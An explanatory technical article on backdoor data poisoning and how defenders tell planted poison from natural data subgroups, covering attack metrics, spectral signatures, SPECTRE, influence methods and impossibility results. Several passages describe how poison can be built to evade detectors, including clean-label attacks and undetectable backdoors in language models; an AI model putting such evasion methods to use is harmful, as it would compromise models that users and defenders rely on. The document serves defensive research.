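# Tracing backdoor behavior to training data: telling planted poison from natural subgroups

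## Poisoned examples, natural subgroups and ways to trace a behavior to data

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behavior in which the model gives a chosen output whenever a particular trigger, such as a pattern, object or phrase, is present, and otherwise acts normally. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack using classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. One classifier, for photographs of US street signs, labeled stop signs as speed limits when they had a particular sticker on them. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs, so an owner who tested it on those would have noticed little.

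Attackers often create backdoors by planting or altering training examples, which are called poison. A model can also learn to respond to a feature without an attacker if the data contain a natural subgroup, a set of legitimate examples that share the feature and mostly carry one label. The feature is then called a natural trigger. When a model reacts oddly to some object, the right response depends on which of these is the cause. Poison should be removed, and its presence means that an attacker had access to the data. A natural subgroup is part of what the model should learn, so deleting it can make the model worse on inputs with that feature.

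### Cats with squares and cats with hats

A hypothetical training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, including 5,000 labeled "cat". These are the sizes of CIFAR-10, an image collection used in much of the research. In one version, an attacker has put a small red square in the corner of 250 of the images labeled "cat". In the other, there is no attacker, and 250 of the cats wear hats because their owners like to photograph them that way. Squares and hats hardly ever appear in the other nine classes.

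Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the labels. Any image feature that helps predict the label can lower the loss, and the red square and the hat both predict "cat" almost perfectly. The training procedure receives pixels and labels, with no record of who added a feature or why, so the model can learn to output "cat" in response to either feature. It may then classify a horse with a red square or a horse in a hat as a cat.

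Experiments confirm this for small marks. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, stamped a colored pixel or a small X or L shape on images from one CIFAR-10 class and added them to the training data under another class's label. With 250 such images labeled "cat", five different triggers made the model label between 83% and 99% of the stamped test images as cats. A model trained on clean data did so for at most 8%. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 92% and 93%, the same as without the poison.

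Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) also used hats as a trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, without changing the labels. The models they trained were more likely to predict "cat" when a test image contained a hat. Because the hats were planted, the experiment shows that a plausible object can serve as a trigger, but not that real photographs of cats in hats would have the same effect. Researchers have, however, found natural triggers in models that nobody attacked.

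The literature describes planted and natural backdoors in nearly the same words, although the association enters the data differently in each case. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a white 3×3-pixel square becomes "spuriously associated" with the attacker's chosen label. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which examines models that process code, attributes natural backdoors to "spurious shortcut features" in clean but biased data.

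### Measuring an attack

In the example, the red square is the trigger and "cat" is the target label, the output that the trigger produces. The poison rate is the share of the training set that is poison, which here is 250 of 50,000 images, or 0.5%. Some papers instead give the share of one class that is poison, which here is ten times higher, at 5%.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, leave out test images that belonged to the target class from the start:

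attack success rate = Pr[ model(image + trigger) = target label, given that the true label is not the target label ].

The restriction matters for low figures. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a recent survey (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a formula without it. Under that formula, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on a test set with ten classes of equal size, simply by recognizing the real cats.

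An attacker can prepare the 250 images in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the square on pictures of cars and horses and labels them "cat". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps it on pictures of real cats, which keep their correct label. Dirty-label poison is easy for a model to learn, but anyone who looks through the "cat" class will find cars in it.

Clean-label poison is harder to make work because a model can recognize a clear picture of a cat without using the trigger, just as it can without using a hat. When Turner and colleagues only stamped a trigger on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the class stamped, only one of the ten target classes passed 50% success. They then distorted the images before stamping them, so that a model found them hard to classify but a person could still see the right animal.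 This time, 75 images gave more than 50% success for half the classes. The loss on these images, measured without the trigger, stayed high throughout training, which indicates that the model was relying on the trigger to classify them. *Narcissus* (2022) later got clean-label poison to work at 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, which for the cats would be 25 images.

By the same reasoning, a model should learn "hat means cat" only weakly if every cat in a hat is easy to recognize, and more strongly if the hats hide the ears or the photographs are poor. A natural subgroup therefore does not always become a natural trigger, and 250 hats may not have the same effect as 250 squares. But the strength of the effect is not enough to identify its cause, because clean-label squares can also have a weak effect.

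### Two questions to ask of the data

A defender can look for examples that are unusual within their class, such as an image labeled "cat" that differs from the others with that label. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this comparison because ordinary photographs of cats vary so much. Defenders usually compare each image's representation, the vector of internal activations that a model computes for an input. Tran and colleagues found that poison and clean images overlapped as pixels but were separable in a trained network's representations. Their method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which a class's representations vary most and flags the examples that lie far out along it. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses activations to divide each class into two groups, then checks whether one looks like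 poison. This method relies on a real cat and a car stamped with a trigger producing different activations, even when the network labels both "cat".

Some methods also need a trusted set, a small collection of examples that the defender knows to be clean. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to find images in the full training set whose labels it gave a low probability. Trusted data can be expensive to collect, and Chen and colleagues point out that several earlier defenses assumed between 10,000 and 60,000 verified examples for the simple task of reading handwritten digits. They designed activation clustering to work without trusted data.

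In training-data attribution, the defender starts with a result, such as a horse with a red square that the model labeled "cat", and works back to the training examples that caused it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) frames this as a counterfactual question about how the prediction would change if a particular example were altered or removed. The direct way to find out is to remove one example, retrain the model, and repeat for all 50,000, but this usually takes too much computation.

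*Concept Influence* (2026) places the substitutes that need less computation along a spectrum. At one end, researchers train many models on different subsets of the data, then fit a linear function, called a datamodel, that predicts the output on one example from which training examples are in a subset. At the other end are methods that use gradients, the quantities that guide each step of training. Influence functions and related methods such as TracIn and TRAK use gradients to estimate, with far less retraining or none, how the output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The estimate for each training example is its influence score.

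How much a training example contributes to a behavior depends on how the output is measured and on the rest of the data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, computed influence exactly, in a model simple enough to allow it, and still got different rankings of the training examples depending on whether they measured the output by its loss or by the score for one label. Both rankings were correct, because they measured different effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a few poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on their own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples let the model single out the trigger as the feature that goes with the odd behavior. Inspecting examples one at a time can therefore miss their combined effect.

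### Scoring a detector

All these methods score each training example, and the defender flags the examples with the highest scores. Suppose a detector flags 300 images in the class with the squares, and 200 of them carry a square. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, 200 of 250, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags, 100 of 4,750, or about 2%. Now suppose the same detector reacts to hats exactly as it does to squares.

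| | Class with squares | Class with hats |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged images with the feature | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| Flagged images without it | 100 of 4,750 | 100 of 4,750 |
| True positive rate | 80% | undefined (no poison) |
| False positive rate | 2% | 6% |
| False positive rate among the cats in hats | – | 80% |

The screening removes four in five cats in hats, even though its overall false positive rate is only 6%. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends that defenders evaluate such screening within benign subgroups as well as over the whole dataset.

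A low false positive rate can also mislead when poison is rare. Turner and colleagues tried their trusted-set filter on 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones. The false positive rate was below 0.6%, yet about 280 of those 300 images were clean.

Both rates depend on how many examples the defender chooses to flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly picked poison example scores higher than a randomly picked clean one, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For example, if two of ten images are poison and they rank first and third, the poison image ranks higher in 15 of the 16 pairs of one poison and one clean image, so the AUROC is 0.94.

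AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends instead on precision, the share of flagged examples that are poison. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each poison example. In the list of ten, precision is 1 at the first poison image and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is 0.83. Chance level is the share of poison in the data, here 0.2.

The gap between AUROC and AUPRC grows as poison gets rarer. If each clean image in the list is replaced by ten, the list has 2 poison and 80 clean images. The AUROC is still 0.94, but ten clean images now rank above the lower poison image, so precision there drops to 2/12 and the AUPRC falls to 0.58. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives a simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

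AUPRC still isn't the better measure everywhere, and *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) disputes the common advice that it is. For one thing, AUPRC values are hard to compare across data sets with different poison rates. When AUROC and AUPRC rank two detectors differently, AUPRC favors the one that does better at low false positive rates, as *Resolving power* (2023) explains. That part of the ranking matters most to a defender who plans to delete or inspect a few hundred images out of 50,000.

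### What a score leaves out

Each of these methods scores examples by their statistics or their effects, but whether an example is poison depends on how it got into the data and what someone intended by putting it there. The cats with squares and the cats in hats can both form a tight minority within their class, and both can make the model more likely to predict "cat" on new images that share the feature. A detector that finds the minority or measures this effect has found a real pattern in either case, but that doesn't show that an attacker planted it.

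*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on detecting backdoors, calls weaknesses of clean models "natural vulnerabilities". It avoids the term "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model. It also warns that a detector may flag such a weakness as a planted backdoor.

Images that look deliberately poisoned can have innocent causes. Careless or untrained annotators could label a car "cat", and a photo agency's watermark could leave an identical mark on 250 images. An ordinary-looking feature can also be a planted trigger. Abbasi and colleagues list everyday accessories such as glasses among the triggers that attackers use, so an attacker could also choose hats.

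Li and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can tell poison from harmless examples with the same trigger. They trained a language model on science questions that included poison, in which the trigger appeared in certain contexts with a wrong answer, and harmless examples, in which it appeared in other contexts with the right answer. Ranking the training examples by how similar their representations were to those of the triggered prompts found the poison with an AUROC of 0.78, but it also picked out 21% of the harmless examples with the trigger, twice as many as random selection did. TracIn did much better when the researchers measured the output by the score for the answer itself. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 and picked out only 0.1% of the harmless examples with the trigger. Three other attribution methods had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.55, close to chance. In this test, only the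 poison had wrong answers, whereas hats and clean-label squares all have correct labels.

To conclude from a score that data is poisoned, a defender needs either an assumption about what poison looks like or does, or evidence from outside the images and labels. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no defense can work without such an assumption. Outside evidence could be, for example, a provenance record, which states where a training example came from, when, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

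## Theory of when poison and a natural subgroup can be told apart

Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, has methods for finding planted points that come with proofs. The proofs depend on knowing something about the clean data, such as how rarely values fall far from the average. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that nobody can describe photographs this way, for example by giving a formula for how often cats wear hats or which marks may appear in the corner of a picture. Without such a description, they argue, finding a trigger is no different from finding a hat, a background or any other feature that goes with a label.

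### A planted hat and a natural tennis ball

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, one of which is the experiment that pasted computer-generated hats onto cats. ImageNet already contained a few hats, and they note that more careful editing or an image generator could make the altered pictures look untouched. A detector that flagged these pictures for their hats would also flag unaltered photographs of cats in hats.

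The other illustration uses unmodified ImageNet. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on this data predict "tennis ball". This looks like a backdoor, but the training data contains no poison. The case is more debatable than the hats because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball, so the prediction is not plainly wrong.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from these examples and do not prove an impossibility theorem. The examples do not show how often planted triggers resemble natural features, or whether a detector could still do well against most attacks.

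### When two histories lead to the same data

Suppose a training set contains 250 pictures of cats in hats. The cats' owners may have taken and shared them, or an attacker may have gathered the same pictures and submitted them to make hats a trigger. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a detector that sees only the dataset flags both with the same probability, regardless of its statistic or model size. Its true positive rate on such cases therefore equals its false positive rate, where both rates now count whole datasets instead of single examples.

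Usually the two histories would lead to slightly different data. An attacker might choose brighter hats than owners do, for instance. What matters then is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same dataset. "The detector flags the dataset" is one such event. Its probability is the true positive rate under the malicious history and the false positive rate under the innocent one, so

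true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

If the distance between the two distributions is 0.1 and the detector flags 5% of innocent datasets, it catches at most 15% of attacks, even if its designer knows both distributions. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, prove the same limit for filters that screen documents before they enter a searchable collection.

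Detectors that raise few false alarms may do much worse than the limit allows. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), which deals with attempts to find out whether a record was in a model's training data, gives an example where the distance between the distributions is at most 0.10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that distance alone would allow a true positive rate of up to 10.1%. A second measure of the difference between them lowers the maximum to 0.92%.

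The limit also applies to single examples, but small differences between examples can add up over a dataset. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows that the distance between clean and poisoned datasets is at most the expected number of poisoned examples times the distance between one clean and one poisoned example. Suppose each of 250 poisoned images has a 1 in 250 chance of containing a feature that clean images never contain. A search for this feature would find only 0.4% of the poisoned images on average, but it would find at least one in about 63% of poisoned datasets. A defender can therefore have good evidence of an attack without being able to identify most of the poisoned examples.

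Pichler and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem about detecting unknown attacks, though it doesn't address natural subgroups in particular. Their detector is given the exact clean distribution, but its only information about the attack is that poisoned examples have a very different distribution, at a distance close to 1. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number is finite, the detector needs a training set of a certain minimum size. With a distance of at least 0.999 and an allowed error rate of 10%, the minimum is about 10<sup>3697</sup> images for data like CIFAR-10, and about ten rows for Iris, a small table of flower measurements.

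A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose clean data were spread evenly over all possible images, and an attacker drew only from a secret 0.1% of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, yet samples from both look equally random until images start to repeat, which takes an enormous number of draws. A larger collection of clean images would not help tell them apart, and its size does not appear in the theorem's bound.

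Real photographs are far from evenly spread, so the theorem describes a worst case. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that existing detectors work against particular attacks, but conclude that a detector must rely on an assumption about the attack or the data, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can exploit it. In a toy example, their detector projects labeled points onto a line and checks whether the projections have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line replaces about half of the 150 points with shifted copies that have the opposite label. This moves the classifier's boundary but leaves the distribution of the projections unchanged, so the detector misses the attack.

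*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poison that defenders could not filter out even when they knew exactly how it had entered the data. It survived 11 defenses that work on the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. An attacker who also controls training can do more. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that, for a large class of networks, such an attacker can make backdoored and honestly trained models close in total variation distance, so that even a defender who can read every weight cannot reliably tell them apart.

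### Four assumptions that subgroups can also satisfy

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses into four families by what they assume. Each assumption rules out some attacks, but under each one, some natural subgroup also fits the description of poison.

Some defenses, including spectral signatures and activation clustering, rely on poison and clean examples having separable representations. But natural subgroups can be separable too, as Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They studied a network trained on pictures of skin lesions labeled only as benign or malignant. Some of the benign pictures contained a brightly colored patch, which is about as close as ordinary data come to a trigger like a red square. The network's representations of these pictures were separable from those of the other benign pictures. Subgroups can be separable partly because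 a model's prediction depends only on the representation, so if the model makes more mistakes on one subgroup than on the rest of its class, their representations must differ to some degree. Poison doesn't have to be separable, because an attacker who knows about this kind of defense can design poison that blends in with clean examples.

A defender can instead assume that the trigger has a certain form, for example that it is small or always has the same shape. A photo agency's watermark, such as a copyright sign, also fits this assumption. If the agency mostly supplies pictures of cats, its pictures are a natural subgroup with a small, fixed mark and one main label. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) tests its defense on a copyright sign planted as a trigger. Defenses that look for small triggers miss the pasted hats.

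Jin and colleagues' own defense assumes that training on poison does not make a model better at classifying clean examples, and that training on clean examples does not make it better at classifying poison. To test whether two sets are incompatible in this sense, one trains a model on a random part of the first set, measures its error on the whole of that set, and then repeats this with the second set added to the training data. The sets are incompatible if adding the other set does not reduce the error on either one.

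If a dataset consists of two fully incompatible groups, the smallest subset that best predicts itself provably lies entirely within one of them. Removing that subset and repeating the search separates the groups. The proof does not require either group to be malicious. For example, a class labeled "crane" that contains both birds and building machines could meet the incompatibility condition, since pictures of machines hardly help a model recognize birds.

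The separation alone does not show which group is poison, so Jin and colleagues add a vote. They train a model on each subset, and the model votes for every other subset on which it gets more than half the labels right. Models trained on larger subsets cast more votes. The vote is reliable if models trained on clean data do better than chance on all other clean data. The cranes do not meet that condition, and if most of the pictures show birds, the pictures of machines could be voted out as poison. Clean-label poison can cause the opposite error. Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker can construct it so that training on it helps a model classify clean examples, and it then passes as clean.

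The fourth family assumes that each feature a model needs occurs in more clean examples than the attacker can change. Some of these defenses train separate models on different parts of the data and let them vote on each prediction. A few altered examples can affect only a few of the models, so the defender can guarantee that certain predictions would stay the same however the attacker altered those examples. The guarantee covers any change to up to a fixed number of examples, including the removal of a whole natural subgroup within that limit. If it covers 250 changes, the guaranteed predictions cannot depend on whether the 250 cats in hats are in the data.

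This is a drawback because many useful features are rare, such as those of a dog breed with only a few dozen photographs. The guarantees have also been weak in practice. The best result Jin and colleagues cite, from 2022, covered 16% of CIFAR-10 against 50 poisoned images.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the model, but that feature could also be a natural one.

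### Spare capacity and wrong labels

All these defenses assume that a model has enough capacity to learn a trigger along with its ordinary task. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) worked out when it does. They consider problems with two labels in which some classifier of the chosen type labels every example correctly, and a learner that picks a classifier with the fewest training errors. The attacker uses dirty-label poison, with a trigger that doesn't change an example's true label.

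Suppose the classifier computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean picture. The weight on that pixel then has no effect on clean pictures. An attacker can light up the pixel in pictures of dogs and label them "cat". A large weight on the pixel lets the classifier fit these examples without changing its predictions on clean pictures.

Manoj and Blum call the amount of such room the memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the classifier can label in every combination while still classifying clean data correctly with probability 1. For linear classifiers like the one above, it is at least the number of dimensions that the clean data leave unused.

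They prove that if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists, and if it is 0, none does. More clean data does not prevent the attack. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how complex the type of classifier is and how reliable the backdoor should be, so the poison rate can be tiny in a very large dataset. The capacity can be 0, for example, when a linear classifier has clean data throughout the region of possible inputs, because the clean examples around every part of the boundary fix its position.

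Spare capacity also allows natural triggers. If horses in hats never occur in ordinary data, a classifier can label them "cat" or "horse" without making a mistake on any training or test picture. High capacity therefore shows that the model could have a backdoor, but it is not evidence that someone planted one.

The second half of the work is more useful for telling poison from a natural subgroup. Manoj and Blum compare filtering, in which a defender removes enough poison to make training safe, with robust learning, in which the defender trains a classifier that stays correct whichever permitted trigger someone adds. They prove that the two tasks are nearly equivalent. With a good filter, the defender can train on the remaining data and minimize the error under the worst permitted trigger. The full version of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* also describes how to use robust learning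 to filter. The defender splits the data at random into halves and trains a robust classifier on each. Each classifier then labels the other half, and the defender deletes every example whose given label differs from the classifier's.

In the running example, a robust classifier ignores red squares. It recognizes a car stamped with a red square as a car, which contradicts the label "cat", so the defender deletes the picture. It should recognize a cat in a hat as a cat, which matches the label, so the defender keeps that picture. In this case, the theory does offer a way to remove poison and keep a natural subgroup.

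It holds only under several conditions:

- The defender knows which triggers are possible, and none of them changes an example's true label.
- The poison has wrong labels.
- Poison makes up at most a third of the data when the defender goes from filtering to robust learning, and at most a sixth in the other direction.
- There are enough clean examples for the complexity of the classifier.

The equivalence concerns how much data the tasks need. It extends to computing time only if the defender can efficiently minimize the error under the worst trigger, which is possible for some linear classifiers. Manoj and Blum warn that their result on detecting poison through robust training does not automatically cover deep networks.

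For natural subgroups, the condition on labels matters most. Correctly labeled cats pass the filter whether they have squares or hats. But if the hats hide the cats' faces, the robust classifier may misclassify these cats, and the defender then deletes correctly labeled examples. The theorem allows this because it limits only the overall loss of clean examples, which can be up to 10%. The 250 cats in hats are 0.5% of the data, so a filter could delete all of them and stay within that limit.

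Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can convey the rule for which inputs are triggers only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs such a rule has learned it from those labels, so a defender with as many labeled observations of triggers and ordinary inputs can run the same procedure and recover the rule. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery. But the defender first needs examples that someone has marked as triggers, and Kaneko distinguishes recovering a rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. Recovering a rule also doesn't show that it was planted, since the same procedure could recover the rule "wears a hat" from a model that learned it from unpoisoned photographs.

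### Information from outside the dataset

A detector that has only the dataset cannot tell apart two histories that would produce the same data, but additional information may distinguish them. Verified labels are one source of such information. If people check every picture labeled "cat", they will find the stamped cars, which the defender should relabel or remove regardless of who mislabeled them. Checking labels does not help with clean-label poison, because its labels are already correct.

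A trusted set can show whether a feature occurs naturally. If hats appear in 0.5% of honest pictures, a random trusted set of 1,024 pictures will contain about five and has about a 0.6% chance of containing none. With only 100 pictures, that chance rises to about 61%, so small subgroups are easy to miss. Pichler and colleagues show that enough clean samples can be almost as good as knowing both distributions, but only for problems in which a detector can learn from clean samples to recognize data from elsewhere. That data could come from an honest source, like a new photo agency whose watermark does not appear in the trusted set. Even if the trusted set contains hats, an attacker can still add more of them to the training data.

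A limit on how many pictures an attacker could have changed can show that a large group is mostly genuine. If the limit is 50, at least 200 of the 250 cats in hats are genuine, and deleting the whole group would mostly remove real data. A group of 40 could still be entirely poison. The limit has to come from how the data were collected, such as how many pictures one account could upload, because it cannot be inferred from the pictures.

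Where the data came from can help tell the two histories apart even when the pictures are identical. Pathak and Sharma note that their limit doesn't apply to checks on sources, because these use more than the documents' content, but such checks require a way to verify identities that open collections often lack. Suppose that in the innocent history 200 owners uploaded the cats in hats over several years, and in the malicious one a single new account uploaded them in an afternoon. With upload records included, the total variation distance between the two histories could be close to 1. An attacker who can forge the records, or spread the uploads over 200 accounts and several years, can reduce the distance toward 0.

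## Experiments on planted poison with spectral signatures

Researchers who plant poison know which examples a detector should find, so they can measure how well it works. Tran and colleagues did this for spectral signatures in 2018, and others have since tested and modified the method on images and computer code. Nearly all of these experiments count how much poison a filter removes, but few look at which clean examples it removes. Much of what follows about natural subgroups therefore comes from the mathematics of the method.

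### The algorithm

The defender starts with a training set and an upper guess at how many poisoned examples it contains, for instance 250. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every example with one label, such as "cat", and record the network's representation of it.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class from each one, which centers them on zero.
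4. Find the direction along which the centered representations vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one centered representation in each row.
5. Score each example by its squared position along that direction.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones. Here that is 375.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

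In symbols, if R(x) is the representation of example x, R̄ the class average and v the top singular vector,

score of x = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

Tran and colleagues expect poison to score highly because the trigger predicts the label by itself, so training should amplify the trigger's signal in the representation. The same reasoning applies to a hat if the network relies on hats to recognize cats.

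The algorithm does not test whether a class contains poison. It removes 375 examples from each class even if nobody has tampered with the data, so an example's removal is not evidence of an attack.

### How far out a group must lie

A lemma gives conditions under which the scores are sure to separate two groups. Let ε be the share of the class that is poison, which must be below one half. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within each group, in any direction. The lemma requires that

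squared distance between the two group averages ≥ 6σ²/ε.

There is then a cutoff with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

If poison makes up 5% of the class, the squared distance between the averages must be at least 120σ², which means they are at least about 11σ apart. At 10%, the minimums are 60σ² and about 7.7σ. A rarer group has to lie further out because it has less effect on the direction of greatest variance. The separation can be imperfect even when the condition holds. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned ones, up to 237 clean images could lie beyond the cutoff and up to 12 poisoned ones could fall short of it.

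The lemma depends only on the sizes, averages and variances of two groups, not on whether one was planted, so it can also apply to natural subgroups. If 250 cats in hats make up 5% of the class and their average representation is 11σ from that of the other cats, the algorithm would rank at least 95% of the cats in hats above at least 95% of the other cats.

### When the top direction follows a natural subgroup

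A class can also contain both poison and a natural subgroup. Which of them the top direction follows depends on how much variance each adds. The proof of the lemma includes a formula for the covariance of the class, the matrix that gives its variance along every direction:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ<sub>clean</sub> + εΣ<sub>poison</sub> + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Here Δ is the difference between the two group averages. The last term is the variance due to the gap between the groups. Along the line joining the averages, it equals ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between them. A large group can therefore add more variance than a small group that is much further away.

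Suppose a class of 5,000 cat images includes 100 poisoned images (2%), whose average is 8σ from that of the ordinary cats. They add 0.02 × 0.98 × 64σ², or about 1.25σ², to the variance in that direction. Another 1,500 images (30%) show cats indoors, and their average is 4σ from that of the ordinary cats in a perpendicular direction. They add 0.30 × 0.70 × 16σ², or 3.36σ², to the variance in that second direction. The top direction, along which variance is greatest, therefore points almost exactly toward the indoor cats, even though the poisoned images' average is twice as far from that of the ordinary cats.

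If the defender correctly guesses that 100 images are poisoned, the algorithm removes 150 images from this class. If each group is normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction, about 143 of the removed images would be real images of indoor cats and only one would be poisoned, so the backdoor would remain.

This does not contradict the lemma, which treats the indoor cats as part of the clean data. The cats raise that data's largest variance from σ² to about 4.4σ², so the poison would have to be about 36σ away for the guarantee to hold.

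### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tried 18 combinations of trigger, source class and target class on CIFAR-10, once with 250 poisoned images and once with 500. In 20 of the 36 runs, the filter removed all the poison. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 1.5 percentage points higher than for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images was still between 92% and 93%.

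Ten or more poisoned images remained in only four runs, all of which used 250 images and had an original attack success rate below 90%. This suggests that a trigger the network learns less well leaves a weaker trace in its representations. In these runs, too little poison remained to restore the backdoor.

The method can also fail when there is too much poison. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026), which also included unpoisoned controls, reports an AUROC of 0.934 at a poison rate of 1%, 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. When poison is 10% of the whole training set, it makes up half of the target class. The class average then lies midway between the poison and the clean images, so both get similar scores.

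### Cats and dogs as "pets"

Tran and colleagues recognized that their method needs poison to differ from clean examples much more than clean examples differ from each other. To test a more varied class, they merged cats and dogs into one class called "pets". They then planted pictures of cars stamped with a trigger and labeled "pets", using four triggers at two poison rates. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In eight more runs, they planted stamped pictures of pets labeled "automobile", and at most six poisoned images remained after filtering.

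The covariance formula suggests why the filter succeeded. Two groups of equal size at a distance d from each other add d²/4 of variance. Poison that makes up 5% of the class and lies at a distance D from the rest adds 0.0475D², which is more than d²/4 if D is at least 2.3 times d. So the stamped cars were probably more than twice as far from the pets as the cats were from the dogs. That is plausible because training a network to give cats and dogs the same label does little to separate them.

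The experiment shows that the filter can find poison even in a class with a broad natural division. It does not show what happens to a small natural subgroup tied to one label, such as the cats in hats, because cats and dogs each made up half of their class and the filter removes far too few images to delete either group. A more direct test would put 250 real photographs of cats in hats into an unpoisoned class and count how many the filter deletes. Tran and colleagues reported how much poison remained and how accurate the new network was, but not which clean images the filter removed.

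### How many clean examples the rule removes

The removal rule discards clean data even if it catches every poisoned image. Suppose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes contains 250 poisoned images and the defender guesses that number correctly. The algorithm removes 1.5 times that number, or 375 images, from each class, for a total of 3,750. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so at least 3,500, or 93%, are clean. The minimum clean share is the same for any correct guess, since 1 − 1/(1.5 × 10) ≈ 93%.

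When a defender knows the target label and filters only that class, at least a third of the removed images are clean. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) says that the 2018 evaluation assumed this knowledge. Its results therefore do not show how much a defender without it would lose by having to filter every class.

The losses may also fall mainly on one subgroup. If 250 cats in hats have the highest scores in an unpoisoned class, the filter deletes all of them along with 125 other cats. The damage would hardly show in overall accuracy. If cats in hats are as rare in the test data as in the training data, they make up 0.5% of the test images, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

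### Rescaling the natural variance

In the example with indoor cats, spectral signatures miss the poison because the clean data vary more in another direction. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in real representations. They put a one-pixel trigger on pictures of trucks and labeled them "deer". Spectral signatures removed 471 of the poisoned images when there were 500, but only 103 when there were 250 and none when there were 125. In the run with 125, the filter deleted only clean deer images, which made the poison a larger share of the class. The attack success rate rose from 63% before filtering to 83% afterwards.

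Their own method, SPECTRE, rescales the representations before it looks for outliers. It works in four steps:

1. Keep only the directions in which the class varies most, usually fewer than 100 of the original 4,096. A class of 5,000 images is too small for a reliable estimate of the covariance in all 4,096.
2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean images with robust statistics, which limit the effect of a small share of unusual points.
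3. Use the estimate to rescale the data so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. This is called whitening.
4. Score each example on several directions at once, with more weight on those where the rescaled data still vary most, and remove the highest scores.

Whitening solves the problem with the indoor cats. They make up 30% of the class, far too much for the robust estimate to exclude, so their variance counts as clean. Rescaling shrinks their distance from the ordinary cats from 4 units of σ to about 1.9. The poison stays about 8 units away because the clean images vary little in its direction. The poison now adds the most variance, so the top direction points toward it.

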